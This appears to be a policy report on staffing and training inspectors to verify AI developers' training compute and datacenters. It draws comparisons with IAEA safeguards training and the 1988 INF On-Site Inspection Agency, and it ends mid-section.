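# Building state technical expertise for inspecting AI developers and datacenters

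## What inspecting an AI developer or datacenter involves

An AI inspectorate checks, for a government or group of governments, what AI companies build and how they use their computers. Its inspectors have a legal or agreed right to enter a site, see records and compare them with what the company declared. Nuclear plants, chemical works and banks have had inspectorates for decades, but the idea is new for AI, and much of the difficulty is finding people who could do the job.

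An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process text, images and other data, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. The chips are accelerators, specialised processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. An AI datacenter is a building that houses these chips, the cables that let them work as one machine, and the power and cooling equipment they need. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and that xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 in July 2024.

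A training run's compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Lawmakers use compute as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission and supply evidence. This rule doesn't forbid any training run, but the government still needs someone who can tell whether a reported figure is correct.

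The time needed to prepare for verification is a second reason to hire such people before any limit on training exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that serious work on checking compliance with AI rules would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before the checks could run at full scale. They also note that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after working out how to verify it, which took decades. If a government waits for a treaty before training experts, it may be unable to get one.

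The work divides into three jobs: auditing a training run, verifying the use of compute, and inspecting a facility.

### Auditing a training run

An auditor starts with the developer's own account of a training run and checks whether its parts are consistent. Logs show how many accelerators were working at each moment and how heavily they were used. The code and its settings specify the model's design and the data it was trained on. Checkpoints are dated copies of the model's parameters, which the training program saves during the run so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a gap in the series needs an explanation. The auditor can also question the people who ran the training.

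Much of the checking is arithmetic. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate compute. One multiplies hardware figures: the number of accelerators, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached. The other works from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the correction, which is why the formula multiplies by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a longer calculation that accounts for very long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

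Because the two estimates draw on different records, a developer who falsifies one has to falsify the other to match. Among 23 models with enough published detail, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, so a gap well above the average would not count. They concede that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting. A company that falsifies everything consistently will pass unless the regulator or a trusted third party gets access to the hardware.

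Which compute to count is partly a legal question. The Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding this compute where other training runs could reuse the data. Two honest auditors applying different rules could therefore reach different totals from the same logs.

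Interviews can cover what documents miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors review code, check that the developer has kept the promises in its safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough), and hold semi-structured interviews with key staff. According to Erben and colleagues, hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. An interviewer with technical knowledge can therefore ask about the crashes, restarts and staff complaints that a real training run would produce and an invented one would lack. Wasil and colleagues worry about a simpler evasion than forging logs, in which the company moves the work to an organisation that never registered as an AI developer.

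### A declaration, factor by factor

Suppose a developer declares a run on 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 31 times the EU threshold. The figures are realistic. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second in the common 16-bit number format, and training a language model typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

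| Declared factor | Evidence an inspector needs | How a false figure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators | Purchase and delivery records, rack map, serial numbers seen on site | Power draw and cooling too large for the declared number |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | Chip model, manufacturer's datasheet, number format in the training code | More work per chip than the declared format allows |
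| 90 days | Scheduling logs, dated checkpoints, electricity or cloud bills | Weeks of heavy load outside the declared dates |
| 40% utilisation | Utilisation logs, tokens processed per second | Hardware estimate and 6 × N × D estimate drift apart |

The peak speed is easy to get wrong because it depends on the number format. Accelerators handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8 bits and declared the 16-bit peak would report half its true compute. If the parameter and token counts were honest, an auditor could notice that the work per chip came to 80% of the declared peak, well above the usual range. Utilisation is even harder to establish. Raising it from 20% to 60% increases the calculated total from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors cannot determine the right figure by walking through the building.

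This matters more the closer the developer's true figure is to the threshold. To get this run under 10²⁵ by changing a single number, the developer would have to declare about 3,200 accelerators, less than three days of training, or a utilisation of 1.3%. Fairly crude tools would expose any of these. A developer whose true figure is 1.3 × 10²⁵ would only have to understate its numbers a little, and two honest estimates ordinarily differ by at least that much.

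### Verifying the use of compute

An audit covers the run that the developer declared, but someone has to establish that the same machines were not also used for something else. The cluster in the example could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The more of that capacity the developer can account for, the less could have gone to a hidden run.

When a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's records are a good place to start. Providers already track, for billing, how many accelerators a customer had, for how long and how they were networked. Erben and colleagues think this approach is workable but list several weaknesses. A customer can split a run across several providers, the provider may belong to the same company as the developer, and about 75% of datacenters are outside Europe, where an EU regulator can't easily reach them.

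Power is the obvious independent measure, since every operation costs energy and the operator does not control a meter on the supply line. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much such a meter can prove. They write the power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

with F the operations per second, r the energy cost of one operation, and P₀ everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The trouble is r. It changes with the number format, the values that the chip multiplies and the voltage, and the operator controls all of them. So a cheat runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, cuts the overhead, and spends the saved energy on hidden work, while the total still looks like an honest run that was a bit wasteful. In measurements on NVIDIA's A100 accelerators, the worst case left room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole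 capacity (more than one, because hidden work can use a faster number format). An adversarial schedule that matched the expected energy hid at least 0.41. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell as low as 0.059.

The A100 is an older chip, so the fractions may not hold for newer ones. If they do, 0.41 of the example's capacity would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a second run as large as the declared one. Even 0.059 would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the EU threshold.

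A power meter is more useful for identifying what kind of work is going on. In a large training run, the accelerators all alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of training runs on a cluster whose operator had declared only inference (running a finished model for users), with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the work widely from step to step could avoid detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that a real NVIDIA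 H200 accelerator drew during training, inference and non-AI work, including periods of training hidden within declared inference.

Network traffic offers another outside check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that records a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a cluster. An inspector could later ask the developer to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The method does not cover machines outside the cluster.

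### Inspecting a facility

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a site visit step by step. The procedure is meant for US checks on exported chips but would suit any inspectorate. Before the visit, the company gives the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort them. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the inventory, take time-stamped photographs, and record every discrepancy.

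Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of the whole list. If 1% of the entries are false, a random check of 300 will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 100,000. This holds only if the inspector picks the racks and can recognise a fake.

The second condition is a real worry. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Based on this case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the escorts' credentials on arrival, examine the stickers for tampering, and probe the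 machines to see whether they run. A stronger but slower test is to power up a chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

Inspectors also need to look for rooms that are not on the map, and for this an electrical engineer is more useful than a programmer. The engineer adds up the power the declared racks should draw and compares the total with what the site takes from the grid. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the load on the cooling plant provides a second estimate. Cabling matters too, because accelerators in separate halls can train one model efficiently only if fast links join them. A thick bundle of fibre running through a wall is therefore a reason to inspect the other side. Small hidden rooms will be hard to detect from power use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-class accelerators draws about 10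 megawatts, which implies about 100 megawatts for the site in the example. Adding 1,000 accelerators behind a false wall there would raise the load by 1%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests that combining metering inside a site with accounting on the grid side could tightly limit the size of such a hidden room, but leaves the problem to future work.

Inspectors can only visit sites that somebody has listed, and finding whole datacenters that nobody declared is closer to intelligence analysis than to inspection. Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 10,000 accelerators has cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on so small a building. At 1,000 accelerators, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 accelerators fit in a 12-metre container. The Federation of American Scientists'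 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as one independent check among several. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its map of datacenters, which draws on public sources, covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

### What people can do before the equipment exists

The verification studies broadly agree that human inspectors could start now, but that most of the instruments are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that inspectors with access to datacenters could begin counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, but that the vast majority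 of the other methods reviewed need years of research first.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the options into six layers. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could give some assurance with little preparation, but the amount depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. The other three (security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for power and similar signals) will probably stay open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Re-running a developer's declared work, which greatly narrowed the gap in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, is in the same position between two wary states because it needs a computing cluster that both trust. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that states could not verify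 rules on datacenter computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a fallback that needs no new instrument. Where no method gives enough assurance, the treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off and then allows inspectors to stand guard to confirm that they stay off.

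Most of these papers assume that the inspected party is a hostile state with large resources. A national regulator inspecting a company under its own law has an easier task, because it can demand documents, the company's staff can go to the authorities, and lying carries penalties. In that setting, the pessimism about sensors matters less and the quality of the auditors matters more.

### Evaluators and inspectors

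An inspector checks how a developer made a model and what the developer's machines have been doing. An evaluator, by contrast, tests what the model can do and how it behaves by setting it tasks, trying to get around its safeguards and recording the results. Much of this requires only a connection to the model.

Model evaluation and compute inspection cannot replace each other. An evaluator who establishes that a model gives real help with a cyberattack may still not know whether its training took 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, or whether the developer has a stronger, undisclosed model. Measuring the compute to within a factor of two does not show what the model will do when someone asks it for help with a weapon. The two can still support each other. Test scores rise fairly predictably with compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest using them to spot-check compute declarations that look too low.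 Scher and Thiergart point out that a test is worth little unless someone has confirmed that the tested model is the one the company trained or deployed.

In practice, the boundary depends on how much access the outsider gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest, which is evaluators' work, is a test through the developer's programming interface that lasts a few weeks to a few months and draws on limited non-public information. A more extensive level takes months or longer and adds internal documents, some continuous monitoring and interviews with staff in several departments. The highest level, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises it, includes short-notice visits to facilities and destructive testing of sample hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself calls this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

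### The skills an inspectorate would need

| Skill | Use in an inspection | Where most such people work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Reading training code, logs and checkpoints; judging whether a utilisation figure is believable | Frontier developers, large cloud companies |
| Chip hardware | Telling an accelerator from a replica; checking number formats and firmware | Chip designers, server makers, cloud companies |
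| Datacenter and electrical engineering | Tracing power, cooling and cabling | Builders, utilities, datacenter operators |
| Security | Spotting doctored logs; keeping the company's secrets safe during the visit | Spread across industry and government |
| Forensic accounting | Following purchases, leases and cloud bills | Accounting firms, tax and fraud offices |
| Interviewing | Questioning staff; noticing accounts that do not match | Police, regulators, older inspectorates |
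| Law | Fixing what inspectors may see and what counts as compute | Government, law firms |

The last four rows describe people whom a government already employs or could easily hire, and who would need to learn something about AI. Electrical engineering skills are also common, and commercial datacenter inspection already exists. Applied Technical Services, an American testing company, offers with its partner SGS to inspect datacenters from design through operation. But these inspectors work for clients who want a building to run properly, which is a different task from looking for something the owner has hidden. Construction workers are also in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* reports that the datacenter company Crusoe raised wages by 30% to draw workers to its site in Abilene, which needed more than 9,000 of them at its peak.

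Of the seven skills, machine-learning engineering on the scale of a frontier training run is the hardest to find. Wasil and colleagues see it as the main difference from nuclear inspection, where inspectors examine a physical material. Universities teach the basics, but few people outside the large companies have kept tens of thousands of accelerators working on one model, and the companies publish little about how they do it. Erben and colleagues, writing for the regulator's own research service, say that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. No single recruit will have all seven skills, so an inspectorate would have to send mixed teams, and the number of teams may well depend on how many engineers with large-scale training experience it can hire.

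## How the IAEA trains nuclear safeguards inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work it calls safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

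Few recruits already know how to do safeguards inspections, so the IAEA hires engineers and scientists who know the nuclear industry and trains them to inspect it. A government that wanted to inspect AI developers would have to do much the same with AI specialists.

### Getting hired

Recruits are usually well into their careers. The head of the IAEA's training section and two colleagues wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2001) that applicants needed a university degree in nuclear science, chemistry, physics, engineering or electronics, though an accounting degree could also be relevant. Applicants also needed at least six years of nuclear experience for a post at grade P-3, a middle rank for United Nations professionals, or ten years for a P-4. The Agency preferred people who had helped to run a nuclear facility, and it wanted some experience of safeguards.

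The requirements for technical staff look similar today. In *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)*, a 2026 vacancy for a role supporting inspections, the IAEA asks for a relevant degree and at least five years' experience with measuring, imaging or containment equipment.

According to the IAEA, one class of 13 recruits from about 2010 included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear safety commission, a Nigerian who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and an Indonesian with 20 years' experience as a safety engineer.

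The IAEA is slow to hire inspectors. Applications for one round of posts, advertised as *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*, closed on 20 May 2024, and the IAEA told applicants that the next intake would start training in February or March 2025, about nine months later. Some of the steps in between are specific to an international body. The Board of Governors, on which member states sit, has to approve each new inspector's assignment, according to another IAEA notice with the same title. The states that the inspector will visit also have a say in who is sent.

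### The introductory course

Every recruit begins with the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which is meant to bring people from very different jobs to the same level. The course lasts six months and has ten modules, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Some of it covers law and organisation, but in 2001 the practical teaching centred on three skills.

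Nuclear material accountancy is similar to auditing a bank. The inspector compares a plant's books with the state's reports to the IAEA, then confirms that the material is there.

Non-destructive assay means measuring the radiation from an item to find out what it contains without opening it. Fresh fuel containing enriched uranium emits gamma rays, so an inspector can scan it with a hand-held detector. Spent fuel gives off a faint ultraviolet glow under water, which another device makes visible. The IAEA's *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006) shows inspectors using both devices.

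Containment and surveillance covers the time between visits. Inspectors learn to fit seals and service cameras, and to recognise tampering with either.

After classroom training, recruits practice an inspection at a working reactor, which the Agency calls the Comprehensive Inspection Exercise. They learn how the plant keeps its accounts, audit the records, verify fresh and spent fuel, check the seals and cameras, and write everything up as they would after a real inspection. The Agency held three of these exercises in the year to June 2025. Recruits also take exams. The class of about 2010, for example, had to pass written and oral tests.

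The course grew from ten weeks in 2001 to three months in about 2010 and six months by 2025. The IAEA has not given a reason, but the job became broader over the same period, and recruits now have more instruments and kinds of evidence to learn.

### Supervised visits and later courses

New inspectors then go into the field with experienced ones. An inspector at grade P-3 reports to a section head and a senior inspector, and works closely with a P-4 colleague. As of 2006, up to ten inspectors went to a complex facility, but one or two normally carried out an inspection, so a newcomer on an ordinary visit may be half the team.

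Within a year or two, inspectors must take further courses in measurement and in inspecting more complicated facilities, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Plants that handle nuclear material in bulk form, such as powder or liquid, are hard to inspect because inspectors can't simply count fuel assemblies. In 2001 the curriculum included a course on these plants, another on factories that make reactor fuel, and a measurement course at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

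The IAEA added further courses after failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was revealed in 1991. Iraq had hidden part of it inside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA (2020) acknowledges that its inspectors' routines had worked well for declared material, but that it was poorly equipped to find anything else. It began a reform programme in 1993 and then introduced the new training. In a course on "enhanced observational skills", inspectors practised noticing and remembering equipment or structures that did not fit a state's declaration. Other courses taught them which signs point to secret nuclear work, how to take swipe samples that pick up traces of undeclared material, and how to combine everything known about a state into one evaluation.

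Training continues throughout an inspector's career. In the year to June 2025, the department ran 47 different courses for inspectors, analysts and other staff, repeating some for a total of 78 sessions.

### How long qualification takes

The IAEA has published most of the steps in its inspector training, but not when an inspector may work without supervision, the step that matters most for this report.

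| Stage | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From application deadline to start of training | About nine months | IAEA notice for the 2025 intake |
| Introductory course | Six months | IAEA report of 2025 |
| Visits with experienced inspectors | Unpublished | IAEA Bulletin describes the practice only |
| Courses for complicated facilities | Within a year or two | IAEA Bulletin |

Only the first six months of qualification, from the start of training to the first real inspection, are documented, and the rest is inferred. If a recruit needs several months of accompanied visits before inspecting a simple reactor alone, qualification takes about a year. Qualification for complicated facilities probably takes between one and a half and two and a half years, because the required courses come that late. Counting from the application deadline adds another nine months.

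The IAEA can train an inspector in a year or two only because recruits have already spent about six years in the industry, where other employers trained them as nuclear engineers.

### Where recruits and teachers come from

The Agency has run a traineeship since 1983 to increase the number of qualified candidates from developing countries. The IAEA's *Safeguards training* page gives its length as ten months, but the 2024 programme took nine and the one that starts on 1 February 2027 will take about eight. The *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* offers up to nine places. Candidates need a first degree in science or engineering and a nomination from their government. Trainees receive about €2,050 a month after a larger first payment. They study reactor physics, radiation protection and the nuclear fuel cycle, with an introduction to safeguards practice.

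The traineeship is at best a small source of inspectors. By mid-2025 it had trained 191 people from 75 states, an average of between four and five a year. Many graduates are meant to go home and work for their own nuclear authorities, and those who want to join the IAEA must compete with other applicants.

US universities came to the subject late. In 2008 the US government worried that its safeguards experts were ageing and that nobody was ready to replace them, so it paid for two pilot programmes. *International Safeguards Technology and Policy Education and Training Pilot Programs* (Dreicer, Anzelon et al., 2009) describes both. In the technical programme, 26 students spent about three months as interns at Los Alamos, where they received 56 hours of safeguards teaching and a week of exercises with real nuclear material. The other programme was a two-week course on policy and information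 analysis for 16 people in Monterey, California. Four of them went on to internships at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and three of those four were still working on safeguards a year later, which is encouraging, though the sample is tiny.

Europe has had a one-year master's course in nuclear safeguards since October 2021. It consists of eight months of online modules, six weeks in laboratories and three months of project work, according to World Nuclear News' *ENEN launches Master's course on nuclear safeguards* (2021). Graduates of either programme might become inspectors, but only after some years in a plant or a laboratory.

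The member states' support programmes probably matter more for the training itself. Governments use them to give the IAEA money, equipment, research and staff on top of their regular contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 24 programmes, 23 of them national and one run by the European Commission. In mid-2025, more than 60 of their active tasks concerned training.

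Access to nuclear sites is the part of inspector training that the IAEA would find hardest to buy. Of the 78 course sessions in the year to June 2025, 34 took place outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear facilities. The IAEA says these courses rely heavily on the sites and people that states provide.

States also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts", specialists whose own governments pay for their work at the agency. The training section has sought one to support courses on radiation measurement and help write the procedures that inspectors follow, and another to develop course materials and online teaching.

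This arrangement leaves the school dependent on donors. The regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new skills depends heavily on voluntary contributions. In January 2026 the Agency was looking for outside support to teach inspectors two skills central to their job: measuring spent fuel inside facilities and safeguarding gas centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. It wants some donors to commit to long-term funding for training so that it can plan.

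### A school that came after the inspectors

The IAEA had inspectors long before it set up a dedicated Training Section in 1980. According to IAEA course slides, the safeguards staff numbered 8 in 1957, 56 in 1969 and 282 in 1979. That is growth of about 18% a year over both periods. The first generation of inspectors must have learnt mainly from their previous jobs and from one another.

The section later adopted a method used to train nuclear plant operators. Trainers list what a person must be able to do in the job, build a course for each item, and then check whether the course worked. An agency can only do this once it knows what the job involves, and by 1980 the IAEA had two decades of inspections to draw on.

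The IAEA's slow start is weak evidence of how fast an inspectorate can grow. The Agency had few agreements to enforce in its first decade, and other arms inspectorates recruited far more quickly when governments were in a hurry.

### How many inspectors there are, and how fast the force renews

| Period | Inspectors | New recruits | Field visits a year | Introductory course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
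| 2000–01 | 213 | Not given | Nearly 2,500 | Ten weeks |
| 2006 | 250 | 20–30 a year | About 2,400 | Not given |
| 2008–10 | About 250 | 13 in one course | Just over 2,000 | Three months |
| 2018–20 | About 275 | Not given | 3,011 | Not given |
| 2024–25 | Not given | 11 in one course | Over 3,000 | Six months |

The last two totals for field visits include checks of a plant's design and short-notice access to other buildings, so the number of ordinary inspections may not have risen. The figure of about 275 inspectors is from the 2020 edition of the Agency's brochure. The workforce chapter of its 2025 report gives no newer total but reports that 35% of inspectors were women.

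In 2024 the IAEA carried out verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations with nuclear material. In 2018 its 275 inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field, or about 50 days each. Some inspectors travel for up to 100 days a year.

Inspectors also have the support of a large organisation. The safeguards department had 918 staff and contractors in 2018, including more than two people for every inspector who analysed samples and satellite images, maintained instruments or ran the computer systems. Some of these support staff can also carry out inspections. At the end of 2008, the Agency had 246 approved inspectors in its operations divisions and could call on another 108 professionals from its support divisions.

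At its older intake of 20 to 30 inspectors a year, the IAEA would need 8 to 12½ years to replace a force of 250. The recent intake is much smaller. One class of 11 finished the introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another class of 11 started in March 2025. If the IAEA trains one class of 11 a year, as the 2024 vacancy notice suggests, replacing 275 inspectors would take 25 years. With two classes a year, it would take 12½ years.

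The figure of 25 years is hard to reconcile with the 36-month contracts advertised in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). If everyone left after one contract, the Agency would need about 92 recruits a year to maintain its numbers. So most inspectors must stay for several contracts, or the two recent classes were unusually small, or the number of inspectors is falling. A turnover rate would help to decide between these explanations, but the IAEA does not give one. It does list staff turnover among the reasons it needs help preserving its staff's knowledge.

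Six months of training takes up a sixth of a 36-month contract. An inspector who takes two years to qualify for the complicated facilities and leaves when the contract ends gives the Agency one year of fully qualified work.

### What an AI inspectorate could take over

Practice at working sites is the most obvious thing to copy. Recruits could rehearse in a university or government computing centre, where they would trace the power supply, check a sample of serial numbers and reconcile the logs of a real training run. Trainers could plant errors in the records beforehand for them to find. But few public machines have anywhere near 100,000 accelerators, and the crashes and workarounds that an auditor should ask about are partly caused by scale. To learn about those, recruits would have to practise at a developer's own site, and the developer would have reason to worry about its secrets. Governments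 offer nuclear sites for training because they want the inspections to work, but AI companies may need a legal duty to offer theirs.

Supervised first visits would also work for AI inspectors, but a new inspectorate has no senior inspectors to supervise them. It could pair inspectors from older inspectorates with engineers who can read the training code, though each would be new to the other's work. Someone who has inspected nuclear plants or banks for ten years knows how to run a visit and how to tell when the hosts are stalling.

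Loaned experts are a more awkward fit for AI inspection. The IAEA can borrow staff from national laboratories, which have extensive expertise in nuclear material and mostly do not own the power plants under inspection. Knowledge of frontier training runs is held largely by the developers. An engineer on loan from a developer might have to inspect their own employer, or a competitor whose methods their employer would like to learn. Academics and former industry staff avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but their knowledge goes out of date.

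The IAEA added training in how to look for undeclared nuclear work after it had missed such work in Iraq. An AI inspectorate could teach this skill from the first course. A developer with something to hide will leave it out of its declarations, and inspectors trained only to check declarations are unlikely to find it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

IAEA inspectors measure physical properties that do not change. Uranium-235 emits the same gamma rays now as it did in 1957, so an inspector who learnt to recognise them decades ago would need only an introduction to a new detector. Physics also determines the "significant quantity", the unit the Agency counts in, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, is a legal choice, and the calculations behind it depend on number formats and accelerators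 that change every few years. A syllabus for AI inspectors would therefore need rewriting far more often than one on uranium, and working inspectors would have to retrain repeatedly.

The IAEA usually learns of changes in nuclear technology well in advance. It is preparing for small modular reactors, floating reactors and underground stores for spent fuel. Japan restarted construction of a plant for mixed uranium and plutonium fuel in 2022 and expects to complete the main building by March 2028. In the meantime, the IAEA has been checking the design and having the measuring equipment built. Inspectors of AI developers could not count on that much notice before a new kind of training run.

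A bigger gap is that most of the equivalent instruments for inspecting AI are not ready. The IAEA's introductory course can teach recruits to use a detector because somebody else has already developed it, tested it and written the procedure. The IAEA also sends its samples to 26 qualified outside laboratories. Until similar instruments exist for AI, a course could teach arithmetic, document checks and physical inspection, but much of the rest would depend on the judgement of the people the inspectorate had hired. Six months may be enough to teach a newcomer a standard procedure, but not to develop the judgement of an engineer who has run large training jobs for years.

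A national AI inspectorate could hire faster than the nuclear timetable implies, because it would not face the same constraints as the IAEA. The IAEA tries to recruit from as many countries as possible, and in 2001 its inspectors had 69 nationalities. It must also satisfy its Board and the states it inspects. A national inspectorate would still need its own security checks.

In 2026 the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* offered a tax-free base salary of $71,335, or about $106,700 with the cost-of-living adjustment for Vienna. A senior inspector would start at about $156,900 on the same basis, according to the IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)*. With the rental subsidy and education grant as well, these are good terms for an engineer at a power plant or a national nuclear agency, but AI companies pay their experienced engineers far more.

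The IAEA wants to use AI to review its own data, and AI literacy among its staff is one of the 17 needs for which it most wants outside help. Its 2026 list of needs also includes finding a way to attract qualified people from the technology sector.

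## Arms inspectors recruited at short notice or kept on call

The IAEA takes a year or two to turn an experienced engineer into a fully qualified inspector. In 1988, however, the United States set up an arms inspectorate in five months, starting with no staff, and the inspectorate carried out 114 inspections over the next two months. A government inspecting AI companies would share only some of the conditions that made this speed possible.

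The new agency's job was to check compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Both countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could begin inspecting the other's missile bases 30 days after the treaty took effect.

### Staffing the On-Site Inspection Agency

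Planning began around the time the treaty was signed, with a task force of ten people under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They first had to decide which part of the government should house the inspectors, according to the agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993). The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency knew treaties well, but it had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people. The task force chose the Defense Department. The benefit was soon clear, because the Air Force could fly the inspection teams, and leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year.

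Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been the Army's attaché in Moscow, became director on 1 February 1988. A week later, two civilians and 40 officers and enlisted staff from four armed services reported to a vacant office in Washington. By mid-March they had chosen 200 inspectors, the most the treaty allowed on the approved list at one time, and 50 escorts to accompany Soviet inspectors around American bases.

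Lajoie chose the 20 team chiefs himself. There was no time to write a full training programme or detailed guidance, so he looked for people who could manage without either. "Mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust," he said. Most of them had at least 15 years' service, an advanced degree and good Russian. According to a list on the Federation of American Scientists website, eleven came from the Army, six from the Air Force, two from the Navy and one from the Marines. The first chiefs then helped test and select the rest of their teams.

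A normal team had ten members. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, described the usual mix: a lieutenant colonel or Navy commander as chief, a civilian deputy who probably knew the Soviet Union, two military linguists, some missile operators, and technical analysts from various government agencies. Teams took more SS-20 specialists to bases for the SS-20, a Soviet missile that particularly worried the Americans. Lajoie still thought the chief mattered more than someone who had studied the SS-20 for a dozen years.

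The missile operators came from the American units that the treaty was about to abolish. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 16,701 military and civilian positions in those units in June 1988. Even if all 200 inspectors had come from these units, they would have filled only about one in 83 of the positions. The Defense Department also planned to eliminate all but 885 of the positions by late 1991, so commanders had little reason to keep their people.

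Linguists were harder to get. Each team needed at least two, so the agency needed 40 for the inspections alone, and more for the escorts. One Navy commander worked to get the services to release Russian speakers and other specialists. The linguists took an intensive Russian course before the spring exercises. The Defense Language Institute's *1988 DLIFLC Annual Command History* (1990) lists Russian training for the agency among the year's new initiatives. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna of the Coast Guard, who interpreted on 34 inspections in two years, had worried that she would not know the terminology, but she encountered fewer technical terms than she had feared, and her preparation was adequate.

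Most of the recruits also took an introductory course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials. It can't have lasted more than a few weeks, because the practice inspections started in early April.

### Mock inspections

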